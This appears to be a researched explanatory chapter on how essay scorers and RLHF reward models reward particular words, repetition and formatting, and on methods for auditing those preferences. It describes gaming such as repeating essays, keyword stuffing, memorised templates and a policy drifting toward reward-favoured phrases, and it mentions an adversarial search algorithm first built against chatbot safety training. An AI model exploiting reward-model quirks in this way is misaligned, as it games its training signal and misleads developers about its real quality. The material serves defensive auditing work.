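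The difference made BABEL easy to detect. The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on the same features that e-rater uses for scoring. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a test set. They then ran it on 434,656 essays that students had written in real exams. It flagged 76 of these according to the abstract, or 90 if the counts for each task are added up. Either way, that is roughly one essay in 5,000. Human readers had given all but one of the flagged essays a 1 or lower, or no score at all.

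Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem". He had built BABEL to expose what e-rater rewards, and no student can run it in an exam room. Students can still memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he expected the detector to miss essays written that way. The detector also didn't change e-rater's weights, so e-rater would still reward the same features in any essay the detector didn't flag.

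Cahill and colleagues concede part of this. They write that BABEL essays are probably easier to spot than essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text, and that developers also need better features. But they doubt that less nonsense would mislead e-rater as successfully. They cite Bejar and colleagues as evidence, though the effect of rounding makes that evidence weaker than it looks.

One of the flagged student essays suggests that Perelman's concern was realistic. Its writer seems to have replaced ordinary words with synonyms, much as Bejar and colleagues had imagined. The essay mentions a "perusing entry", evidently meaning a reading passage, and says that a flatworm has no "characteristic predators", presumably meaning natural ones.

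### What students and test takers did

The simplest case of gaming came in September 2020, when many American pupils were studying online. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* reports that Dana Simmons, a history professor in California, found her son in tears after the learning platform Edgenuity marked his short answer within seconds and gave him 50 out of 100.

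Simmons looked at the correct answers Edgenuity revealed afterwards and guessed that the software was searching for keywords. Her son began answering with two sentences followed by a list of every word that might be relevant. For a question about Constantinople's location, he added "wealth", "caravan", "ship", "India" and "China", according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*. He then got full marks on every assignment. Two students at other schools had found that they could paste the question into the answer box, because the question was likely to contain the keywords.

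According to Edgenuity's website, answers to some questions got 100% if they contained at least one keyword and 0% if they contained none. On other questions, the mark depended on how many keywords the answer contained. Edgenuity used a fixed rule rather than a learned scorer, so this case shows less about reward models than e-rater does, and the evidence consists of a few families' accounts. But it does show how quickly writers can find a lexical preference when they get a score after every attempt.

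According to the education blog Curmudgucation (2020), Edgenuity replied that its algorithms were not meant to "supplant" marking by teachers. Teachers could catch gaming by reviewing the marks, but students said that teachers didn't appear to review them.

In high-stakes exams, gaming has become more organised. Perelman cites ETS research from 2012 in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher than human readers did. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools, which taught students to memorise long passages, were one possible cause. A human reader may notice that a memorised passage is slightly off topic, while e-rater would reward its grammar and structure.

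In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025), Samant, Becker and colleagues describe a more flexible way to game a scorer. People memorise a generic essay with gaps for the topic before taking the Pearson Test of English, which can affect access to jobs, university places and residency. One template opens with the claim that there has been "a colossal upsurge in the number of people" who hold some belief. Websites and social media accounts promote these templates as a sure way to get a high score.

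Pearson, the company behind the test, built a detector that compares each response with a list of known templates. On 106 test responses, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. Once it was in use, its detection rate rose with each new release and then declined over the following months. Users of online forums noticed that "the algorithm had changed" and recommended new templates. Pearson has not published the rates, so the speed of the decline is unknown.

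Some online advice did improve, with videos telling viewers that a template alone was not enough and that they had to address the question. The episode still supports Perelman's objection to detectors. If a developer penalises one overused phrase during RLHF but leaves the underlying preference in place, the policy may switch to a similar phrase that the penalty doesn't cover.

Pearson's human markers also had trouble with templates. A marker who sees a template for the first time often gives the test taker the benefit of the doubt, and recognises the template only after reading nearly the same words in several essays. People who label preference data for a reward model face the same difficulty, because a phrase can seem good in the two responses they are comparing even if the policy uses it in half of its responses.

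### Scorers built on language models

Newer essay scorers don't rely on a short list of hand-picked features. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested one at ETS. They trained DeBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text, on 15,528 essays by American school pupils. The scorer resembles a scalar reward model, but it learned from marks from 1 to 6 rather than from choices between paired responses.

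The scorer agreed well with human markers, reaching 0.87 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Ravindran and Choi then edited the 10,356 essays in their test set in several ways and recorded the average change in score:

| Edit | Average change |
|---|---|
| Repeat the essay once | +0.93 |
| Repeat the essay twice | +1.28 |
| Add a paragraph of ornate but empty prose | −0.05 |
| Add ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 |
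| Add ten words typical of low-scoring essays | −0.13 |
| Shuffle the passages between line breaks | −0.06 |
| Shuffle all the words | −2.10 |

Repetition inflated this scorer's marks, as it had e-rater's in 2001. After two repetitions, about half of the essays gained one mark and another 40% gained two. The first extra copy added 0.93 marks on average, and the second added only 0.35 more. Essays that human markers had given a 6 gained almost nothing from two repetitions, presumably because their scores had no room to rise. An average over a set with many top-scoring responses would therefore understate the problem.

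The scorer did not reward inserted vocabulary, and Ravindran and Choi take this as a sign that it scores words in context. Their test shows that a student can't raise a score by pasting impressive words at the end of an essay. It does not rule out a preference for certain words, because the words appeared in a disconnected string, and a penalty for that string could have cancelled out a small bonus for the words in it. To measure that bonus, they would need to put each word where it makes sense, as Bejar and colleagues tried to do with synonyms. Their printed sample also includes "theatre", "platforms" and "extracurriculars", which reflect the essay topics as much as the writer's style.

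Walsh and Ivan studied a scorer that uses GPT-5 models to identify features of a response and a regression to turn those features into a score from 1 to 5. Test takers read about awkward situations, such as a dispute between the leaders of a group project, and explain how to handle them. Walsh and Ivan edited 545 responses, averaging 54 words, and measured how the scores changed. Both work for the company that runs the test, and they examined only this system.

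Repeating a response lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, the opposite of the result with DeBERTa. The two studies also used different tasks, so the language model may not be the only reason for the difference. Restating the scenario or adding a sentence about which skill the question tested made almost no difference to the score.

One stock sentence did help. Walsh and Ivan added a promise to act "in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", the kind of formula test takers memorise, and the average rose by 0.17 to 3.28. They call this effect very small, which is true for one student. But if a developer used the scorer as a reward with a β of 0.05, a bonus of that size would multiply the odds of using the sentence by exp(3.4), or about 30. Some of the bonus may be fair, since the sentence gives some information about how the person would behave.

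Walsh and Ivan also had a smaller model rewrite the responses at different reading levels, and concluded that vocabulary and sentence structure had little or no effect. Neighbouring levels scored almost the same, but the average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex, with one slight dip. The simplest versions averaged 42 words, so they may have lost content and deserved a lower score. The most complex versions, at 49 words, were also shorter than the originals, yet scored 0.11 higher than the originals did.

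## Finding which words and phrases to test

The researchers who tested essay scorers mostly chose their edits by hand, based on what they knew about the scorer or students' habits. An auditor of a reward model can start the same way, with stock phrases and words that language models are known to overuse. But a matched pair can only test wording that someone has thought of. OpenAI looked into "goblin" because a safety researcher happened to notice it, and by then ChatGPT was already using the word with the public.

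More systematic ways of finding candidates range from scoring a whole vocabulary to training a language model to explain the reward model's scores. The auditor still has to confirm most of these candidates with matched pairs.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary

A reward model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so an auditor can test every one. Christian and colleagues did this by ranking every token as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Testing them all means scoring about 128,000 very short texts for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2. The tokens include word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji and blank space.

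The resulting list contains words that researchers would be unlikely to think of testing. One small Gemma model gave a very high score to "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The same model ranked "miraculous" above "miracle", although only "miracle", the noun, answers the question.

The lowest-scoring words on the list are worth testing as well as the highest-scoring ones, because a policy learns to avoid words that lower its score. In a Llama model from the same developer, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly code fragments, but they included "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to score words for minority groups lower because these words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data.

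A list made for one reward model does not carry over to another. Christian and colleagues had the ten models rank more than 7,300 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items ranks higher. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On average, τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's visitors. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they see pictures as well as names, so the 0.29 is weak evidence that the models are wrong. All ten models start from versions of Gemma 2 or Llama 3, and a more varied group might disagree more.

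The wording of the prompt also changes the list. When Christian and colleagues asked for the best thing ever, scores varied more with the sentiment of positive words than with that of negative ones. When they asked for the worst thing, the reverse was true on average, but in only five of the ten models. Some tokens scored well on both prompts, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", even though a good answer to one prompt would usually be a bad answer to the other. "Depends" is a fair reply to either question, but "sonder" isn't, so its high scores on both hint at a preference for the word itself.

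Christian and colleagues also tested whether common words score higher than rare ones. This table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words, before and after adjusting for the words' sentiment.

| Prompt asks for | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing | 7 | 8 |

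Adjusting for sentiment matters because positive words are more frequent in English. On the "best" prompt, sentiment accounts for much of the apparent effect of word frequency, but on the "worst" prompt the preference for common words remains. Christian and colleagues suspect that this preference carries over from pretraining. An auditor who swaps a common word for a rare synonym may therefore measure the effect of frequency along with that of the word itself.

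The main weakness of this method is that one-word answers are unlike normal writing, and their scores depend largely on whether the word answers the question. "Crucial" is a poor answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?", but it could still raise the score of a paragraph. There is also no reason to expect that mentioning love would raise the score of an explanation of tax law just because "love" is an excellent answer to the question. An auditor could get closer to normal use by trying every word in the same gap in an ordinary sentence, but most words would make no sense there.

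The method also can't cover phrases, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token sequences. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm first developed to defeat chatbots' safety training. It starts with a string of tokens, uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which replacements would raise the score, tries some of them and repeats. In one search, using a prompt that asked for the best thing ever, the algorithm started with a row of x's and reached a score of 9.68 with a text that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The best single token had scored 4.56 on a similar prompt.

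A policy is unlikely to write that sentence, but parts of it, such as the friendly sign-off and the markers for bold text, are worth testing in normal responses. Running the algorithm requires access to the reward model's weights, while scoring single tokens only requires submitting text and reading the score.

### Statistics on preference data and scores

Reward models learn from preference data, so they may favor words that are much more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. An auditor can find these words by counting how many chosen and rejected responses contain each word and expressing the imbalance as an odds ratio. If "crucial" appears in 60 of 1,000 chosen responses and 20 of 1,000 rejected ones, the odds are 60/940 and 20/980, and the odds ratio is 3.1. This takes very little compute, but counting single words misses phrases, formats and effects of position.

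Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, extended the idea to any pattern that a line of code can detect. Their program works in four steps:

1. It shows a language model batches of examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns that recur. For each pattern, the language model also writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A second language model checks whether the code matches the description, and the first one rewrites it if necessary.
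3. The program merges patterns that have similar descriptions and occur in mostly the same texts.
4. It runs the remaining code on the whole dataset, which it has split into two parts. It keeps a pattern only if the pattern's association with a label is significant and large enough in both.

Ravuru and Srivastava designed this for text classifiers, but they ran it on each of the six parts of RewardBench 2, with "chosen" and "rejected" as the labels. In the Safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. In Focus, nine of the ten leading patterns did not concern words, and length and formatting dominated on the rejected side. In Ties, longer responses had an odds ratio of 2.0. The program's output also included instructional openings in Math and Markdown headers in Factuality. In the part on following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidates passed.

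Ravuru and Srivastava say that these results recover known reward-model biases, but they did not test a reward model. RewardBench 2 is also a test set, so the associations show which shortcuts would help a reward model score well on it. Some of the associations, such as the one with apologetic refusals, may not reflect shortcuts. Refusing is the right response to a harmful request, so apologetic refusals would be common among the chosen responses even if the apology itself had no effect on the choice.

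Their experiments on classifiers show that a pattern associated with the labels in a dataset may not affect a model's predictions. In a standard dataset of sentence pairs, the program selected ten patterns that were associated with the labels. Tests in which a language model edited the patterns out showed that nine affected the predictions of a BERT classifier and six affected those of a RoBERTa classifier. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 affected neither. In two collections of reviews, the selected patterns had an average odds ratio of about 5, but none of the 13 that Ravuru and Srivastava could test had a measurable effect.

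An auditor can avoid this gap by analysing the reward model's own scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with a public dataset of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every response for 19 features, including eloquence, sentiment and refusal, and then fitted a regression:

$$r = \alpha + \beta_1 t_1 + \beta_2 t_2 + \dots + \beta_{19} t_{19} + \varepsilon$$

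Here r is the response's score, and each t is 1 if the response has a given feature and 0 otherwise. Each β estimates how many points its feature adds when the other features stay the same, and ε is the part of the score that the features don't explain. The constant α differs from prompt to prompt, so an easy prompt with high scores doesn't distort the estimates.

Revel and colleagues applied the regression to a small open reward model before and after training it on this dataset. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2 after training. The estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the model already favored eloquence before it trained on this dataset. This kind of comparison can help a developer work out which data to fix.

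The regression can only estimate features that someone has listed, and it only adjusts for those features. If eloquent responses also tend to be more accurate, and accuracy is not on the list, the estimate for eloquence will include some of the effect of accuracy. The effects of features that usually occur together are also hard to separate, so Revel and colleagues left out any feature that overlapped too much with the rest. To test words, an auditor could replace GPT-4 Turbo's labels with a check for whether each word appears. But with thousands of words, many would occur together, and the estimates for rare ones would be very imprecise.

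Disagreements between the reward model and the annotators may be an unreliable source of candidates, because many of them could come from doubtful human choices rather than a faulty preference in the model. In SEAL, the trained reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on only 34% of the pairs the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of those it got right both times.

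### Searching with a language model

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built a search that proposes candidate biases, tests them on edited responses and uses the results to propose better ones. It needs no list of features and no access to the reward model's weights. They applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led RewardBench 2.

The search looks for features that meet two criteria. First, the reward model must score responses higher on average with the feature than without it (an average reward gap above zero). Second, a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, must prefer the version with the feature in less than half of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. The judge stands in for people because asking them about thousands of edits would be too expensive.

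Wang and colleagues searched separately within 20 topics, such as Python debugging, medical advice and dream interpretation, because a preference may exist only for some kinds of prompt. An initial test with known formatting preferences supports this choice. Adding a list changed the score by 0.02 on average across a broad mixture of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

For each topic, the search proceeds as follows:

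1. Language models write a varied set of user prompts. Six open models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, then answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that separate the high scorers from the low ones. To encourage it to suggest undesirable features, Wang and colleagues reverse the scores, so that the reward model's favourites look like the worst answers. They don't mention that they are looking for faults in a reward model.
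3. After merging similar suggestions, the program keeps 64. A rewriter, which is a language model that adds a feature to a response while leaving the rest alone, produces the edited versions.
4. The reward model and the judge evaluate the edits. The program drops weak candidates and favours those for which no other candidate has both a larger reward gap and a lower approval rate from the judge.
5. A language model writes four variations of each of the 16 survivors, and the program tests these as well. After four rounds of variations, it has tested about 320 features and keeps ten.

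Wang and colleagues then tested the remaining features on new prompts with three different rewriters, using a stricter statistical threshold to account for the number of features tested. They also removed duplicates and features that did not seem undesirable. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, ten of the 17 met both criteria.

Most of the 17 concern content, such as advice to keep gathering evidence for a conspiracy theory. These are the ones closest to wording and typography:

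| Feature | Topic | Reward model prefers it | Judge dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | Yes | Not shown |
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Opens by claiming to give "objective analysis" | Political opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Has a "What would change my view" sentence | Political opinions | Yes | Not shown |
| Explains terms in brackets | AI consciousness | Yes | Yes |
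| Uses vocabulary from cognitive psychology | AI consciousness | Not shown | Yes |

"Hope this helps!" failed because the judge did not clearly prefer responses without it. That is reasonable for a single response, where the phrase does no harm. But the judge, like a human annotator, compares only two responses at a time, so it would not detect that a policy ends half of its answers this way. An audit should therefore keep candidates for which the judge has no preference, and drop only those it prefers to see included.

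Triple spaces were the result that surprised Wang and colleagues most. They traced how the search arrived at the idea:

| Step | Feature | Reward gap | Judge's preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

This line of search began with one typing error in one sampled response. The reward model penalised the features in the first two steps, so a search that kept only the largest reward gaps would probably have abandoned it. The selection also considers the judge's preferences, and the judge's strong preference against doubled words may have kept the line going. Each step used a different batch of prompts, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 does not show that triple spaces have a smaller effect than extra spaces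 in general.

When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the reward model tended to prefer them in conversational replies, though not on every topic. They acknowledge that a policy may never produce such rare features, but argue that it is hard to predict which ones will appear during training.

Some of the other findings may have simpler explanations. In several printed examples, the original response is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that." The edited version adds a sentence that suggests seeing a mental health professional or describes how people get caught. Adding almost any relevant sentence might raise the score of such a short reply, so the reward gap may have little to do with the particular feature.

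A search that returns 17 candidates might have missed many others. To test this, Wang and colleagues planted preferences in a reward model and checked whether the language model in step 2 would suggest them. They chose three features that a program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headers, and using lists. They added a fixed bonus to the score of any response with the feature, then added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score.

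The language model often suggested the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions do not depend strictly on what separates high scores from low ones. The suggestions may have been partly guesses, since the features are well-known habits of chatbots, and an obscure word would be harder to guess.

The language model's performance depended heavily on the share of sampled responses that contained the feature, and was best when many had it and many did not. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because the model can't identify a word that is missing from the sample. A word that a policy uses in 0.1% of its responses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. Variations can reach features that are absent from the samples, as they did with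 triple spaces, but the recall test did not cover that part of the search.

Wang and colleagues also compared their settings with two alternatives that test the same number of features: fewer rounds with more variations in each, and a single round with no refinement. The version with the most rounds seemed to do best and the single round worst. This is weak evidence for refinement because they ran each version only once and just six topics produced results.

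### Training a model to explain the scores

Wang and colleagues restart their search for each topic, without reusing what they learned about the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the results of such tests to train a language model to explain one reward model's choices. Given a prompt, two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, the language model suggests specific features that might explain the difference.

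He and colleagues first trained it on 4,825 example explanations by GPT-4o. It then produced several explanations for each of 4,000 new pairs. A rewriter tested each explanation by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, to make explanations that passed both tests more likely and the others less likely.

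On 300 unseen pairs, the explainers that He and colleagues trained passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the reward model and the language model they trained. GPT-4o passed both 35% to 38% of the time. An earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed both 19% to 23% of the time, which supports using open-ended suggestions.

Even so, most explanations failed at least one test, and the tests are lenient because any change in the right direction counts as a success, however small. If an irrelevant edit is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, an explanation with no merit would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. An auditor should also look at the size of the change.

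One of the printed examples shows how an explanation can lead to a phrase worth testing. The prompt contained the statement that FM systems are used for entertainment and a question about what is used for entertainment. The explainer produced the hypothesis that the reward model, a small Skywork model, gives higher scores to responses that mention the source of their information. Deleting "According to the statement" from the better response lowered its score from 2.27 to 0.86. Adding the phrase to the other response raised its score from −1.82 to −0.62, but the rewriter also changed "system" to "systems", so part of that increase may have come from correcting the grammar.

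To look for faults, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model. They kept explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. Another language model grouped these explanations into six categories: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, adding adjacent topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty.

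If the reward model disagreed with people on about a quarter of the pairs, as the one in SEAL did, the six categories come from about a dozen pairs. The human choice may also be doubtful in some of those pairs. But the categories can still suggest words to test. He and colleagues illustrate polished language by replacing "expect" and "around" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with "anticipate" and "approximately", and assertive wording by changing "can" to "should". They give no scores for these sentences, so an auditor would still need to measure the effect of each substitution.

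He and colleagues then retrained each of three reward models using the categories they had found for it. They had GPT-4o add one of the faults to the rejected response in ordinary preference pairs, so that the reward model would learn to prefer the better response despite the fault. Filtering left 528 to 811 of these pairs per model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. For comparison, they retrained a second copy of each model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models prefer responses that exploit their weaknesses.

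| Reward model | Before retraining | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Retraining on ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of each improvement. The targeted pairs helped more clearly on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias, where FsfairX's score rose from 62.6% to 70.4% with them and to 65.1% without them. Accuracy on a general benchmark, JudgeBench, changed by less than two points in each case.

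The results are weaker on the style part of RewardHackBench, which is the closest to word preferences. The targeted pairs did slightly worse than ordinary pairs there for two of the reward models and equally well for the third. The discovered faults evidently contain useful information, but these results don't show that it helps correct preferences about wording. Because the faults appeared only in rejected responses, retraining could also have taught the reward models to penalise them even where they do no harm.

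### What each method can reach, and its cost

The methods differ mainly in where their candidates come from, which determines what they can find.

| Method | What it can reach that others tend to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every token | Words that appear in no dataset or sample, and words that the reward model penalises | 128,000 to 256,000 very short scorings per prompt |
| Counting patterns in preference data | Imbalances in the training data, before anyone trains a reward model | Very low for words; some language-model calls for UNMASK's patterns |
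| Regression on scores | Estimates for many features at once, without editing any text | Labels for every response, which are free for words but need a language model for traits such as eloquence |
| Search with a language model | Features that nobody listed, including ones that only matter for certain topics | Up to about 11,000 combinations of feature and prompt per topic, each needing edits and many needing a judge |
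| Trained explainer | Reasons for individual scores, quickly once training is complete | About 3.5 hours on one GPU for the smaller explainers, plus rewrites for 4,000 pairs, repeated for each reward model |

The figure of 11,000 comes from Wang and colleagues' settings of 64 features on 16 prompts in the first round and up to 80 features on 32 prompts in each of the next four. The judge was their largest expense, which is why they studied only one family of reward models. An auditor who cares only about wording could save money by measuring reward gaps first and calling the judge only for features with large gaps.

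"Goblin" would have been hard to find with any of these methods. It is an unlikely answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Counting would have flagged it only if it was already unevenly distributed in the preference data. The regression, the search and the explainer all depend on sampled responses, and few samples would have contained the word unless the auditor had used the Nerdy system prompt. An auditor should therefore sample from the policy the developer intends to train, under every system prompt planned for training.

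## Building pairs that differ only in the word under test

Once an auditor has a candidate such as "crucial", they build matched pairs to test it. This is hard to do well because changing one word usually changes something else the reward model may score, such as length or fluency.

### What a matched pair estimates

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, treat the effect of a feature on a reward as a question of cause and effect. They imagine two versions of every response, Y(1) with the feature and Y(0) without it, that are identical in all other ways. The quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect:

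$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

X is the prompt, R is the reward model's score, and the average is over all prompts and responses in the audit distribution. Only one version of each response exists at first, so the auditor has to construct the other.

The auditor can also average over only the responses that originally lacked the word, which gives the effect of adding it. To measure what the word contributes where it already occurs, the auditor removes it from the responses that contained it and averages over those. Both averages subtract the reward without the word from the reward with it, so a positive number means that the word raises the score on average.

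The two averages can be far apart, as Reber and colleagues found with real reward models. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of responses, mostly where something is crucial, and adds 0.30 to their scores. In the other 99%, where it fits less well, adding it raises the score by only 0.05. The overall average is 0.0525, which hides the larger effect. Early in training, the policy mostly produces the word where it fits, so the 0.30 is probably the better guide to whether training will reinforce it. The 0.05 is more useful for predicting whether the word will then spread to other responses.

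*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the ideal partner for a response as the one that would exist if one attribute had been different and everything else behind the response had stayed the same. It acknowledges that nobody can generate such a text and uses language-model rewrites as approximations. A single word is easier to change than an attribute such as helpfulness, because a program can replace the word and leave every other character alone. But the replacement can still change how the surrounding text reads.

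### Kinds of edit

Suppose a user asks how to avoid losing photos, and the response is "Back up your photos regularly. A backup is an important safeguard, because phones break." This table shows five ways to test "crucial" on this 14-word response.

| Edit | Edited text | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | "A backup is a crucial safeguard" | "An" becomes "a", the claim is stronger, and a common word gives way to a rarer one |
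| Insertion | "A backup is an important and crucial safeguard" | Two more words, and the sentence repeats itself |
| Deletion, starting from the swapped version | "A backup is a safeguard" | One word fewer, and the claim is weaker |
| Fixed opening | "It is crucial to note the following." before the response | Seven more words, a stiffer tone, and a later start to the advice |
| Full rewrite | "Regularly backing up your photos is a crucial safeguard, because phones can break unexpectedly." | An instruction becomes a statement, two sentences become one, and "unexpectedly" is new |

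Swapping "important" for "crucial" keeps the length almost constant, but it measures the reward model's preference for "crucial" relative to "important". A positive reward gap could mean that the model rewards "crucial" or penalises "important". The result also depends on how well the new word fits. For example, when Bejar and colleagues substituted random synonyms in GRE essays, they changed word length, rarity and sense at once.

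Inserting a word avoids comparing it with another word but always adds length. Deletion starts from a response the policy wrote with the word in it, so the version with the word reads naturally. Fixed openings and closings are easy to add with a program and rarely damage the grammar. However, a seven-word opening makes this response 50% longer but a 300-word response only 2% longer, so its effect may depend on response length.

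Only a full rewrite can add a feature that has no fixed place in the text, such as jargon, and it gives the auditor the least control. The rewrite in the table has exactly 14 words, so a check on length would not reveal its other changes. In a pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print for testing jargon, the plain version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The jargon version is six words longer and mentions "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat. This adds a claim about how exercise works, which a reader might reasonably give it credit for.

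### Placebo edits, control words and carrier sentences

A placebo edit is the same kind and size as the real edit but doesn't change the feature being tested. For the swap above, an auditor could replace "break" with "fail". For the full rewrite, they could ask the rewriter to paraphrase the response without adding "crucial". If the real edits raise the score by 0.20 on average and the placebo edits raise it by 0.15, most of the reward gap comes from editing in general rather than from the feature being tested.

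He and colleagues included an untargeted edit when they tested their rewriter on 50 pairs. Two language models rated each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it changed the intended feature and preserved the rest. The ratings compared the quality of the rewrites, but an auditor could run the same untargeted edits through the reward model as placebos.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared how language models react to dialect with how they react to random spelling errors, which included swapping or inserting 5% of characters and dropping 15%. These errors make the text worse, so they measure a model's sensitivity to noise. An auditor would still need harmless edits to measure the effect of editing itself.

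To help determine whether a reward gap is specific to one word or shared by a whole class of words, the auditor makes the same swap with control words of similar meaning, length and frequency. Frequency matters because some of the reward models that Christian and colleagues tested scored common words higher than rare ones. Suppose that replacing "important" with "crucial" adds 0.25 to the reward, and replacing it with control words adds 0.20 on average. Then only 0.05 is specific to "crucial", and the rest might come from a penalty on "important". The policy would still gain the full 0.25 by making the swap, so the preference can still be harmful even if the controls help to explain it.

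The auditor should also test the word in many carrier sentences, the sentences that surround it. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) measured how replacing "actor" with "actress" changed a classifier's estimate that a film review was positive. The average change was slightly negative in the two test sentences that contained "actor". They replaced up to three other words in these sentences with plausible alternatives, which produced 141,780 new sentences. The average change became positive.

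They deliberately chose sentences in which the swap changed the estimate by less than half a percentage point, so the reversal started from almost zero. Still, the larger set revealed a preference that the two original sentences did not show. For a reward model, it would be better to start with many different prompts and responses, because 141,780 variations on two sentences share most of their wording.

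A swap that preserves the meaning of one sentence can change the meaning of another. In the same study, people judged whether sentences were positive or negative before and after a swap between listed synonyms. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the altered ones. One swap changed a "bad" high school production to an "unhealthy" one. An auditor who uses a synonym list should therefore read a sample of the results or have a language model reject swaps that don't fit.

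### Rewriting twice

Language models are convenient for rewriting responses, but they tend to make other corrections too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when told to change nothing except the target feature. If an auditor compares the original response with the rewrite, the reward gap includes the benefit of those corrections.

Let e be the true effect of a feature and b the average benefit of the incidental changes. The measured effect is the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it. This is e + b when the rewriter adds the feature and e − b when it removes the feature, because the original is then the version with the feature. If half the responses in a dataset have the feature and both halves contain similar errors, the two biases cancel in the average. But most responses lack any given word, so nearly every edit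 in a word audit is an addition, and the result is close to e + b.

The method in *RATE*, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, removes b by comparing two rewritten texts. For a response that lacks the feature, it works as follows:

1. The rewriter adds the feature to the original response.
2. The rewriter removes the feature from the text produced in step 1.
3. The reward model scores both rewritten texts, and the auditor subtracts the score from step 2 from the score from step 1.

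For a response that already has the feature, the rewriter first removes it and then puts it back. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. The difference for each response is then:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks the feature} \\ R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has it} \end{cases}$$

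Neither line uses the original response's score. Averaging δ over the responses that lacked the feature estimates the effect of adding it, and averaging δ over those that had it estimates how much it contributes to their scores. The mean of these two averages, weighted by group size, gives the overall effect.

The rewriter has processed both texts in each comparison, so both should have the benefit b, and subtracting one score from the other removes it. In one example, while changing the opening letter of a film review, the rewriter also turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend", so both texts contained the mistaken "ex-", and it could not affect the difference between their scores.

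Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates are correct on average if two assumptions hold. The first is that the rewriter makes the same kinds of incidental change whether it adds or removes the feature. This assumption can fail. In the jargon example, the rewriter added a claim about fat along with the jargon, but it would have no reason to add one when removing jargon. Rewriting twice cannot cancel a change that always accompanies the feature.

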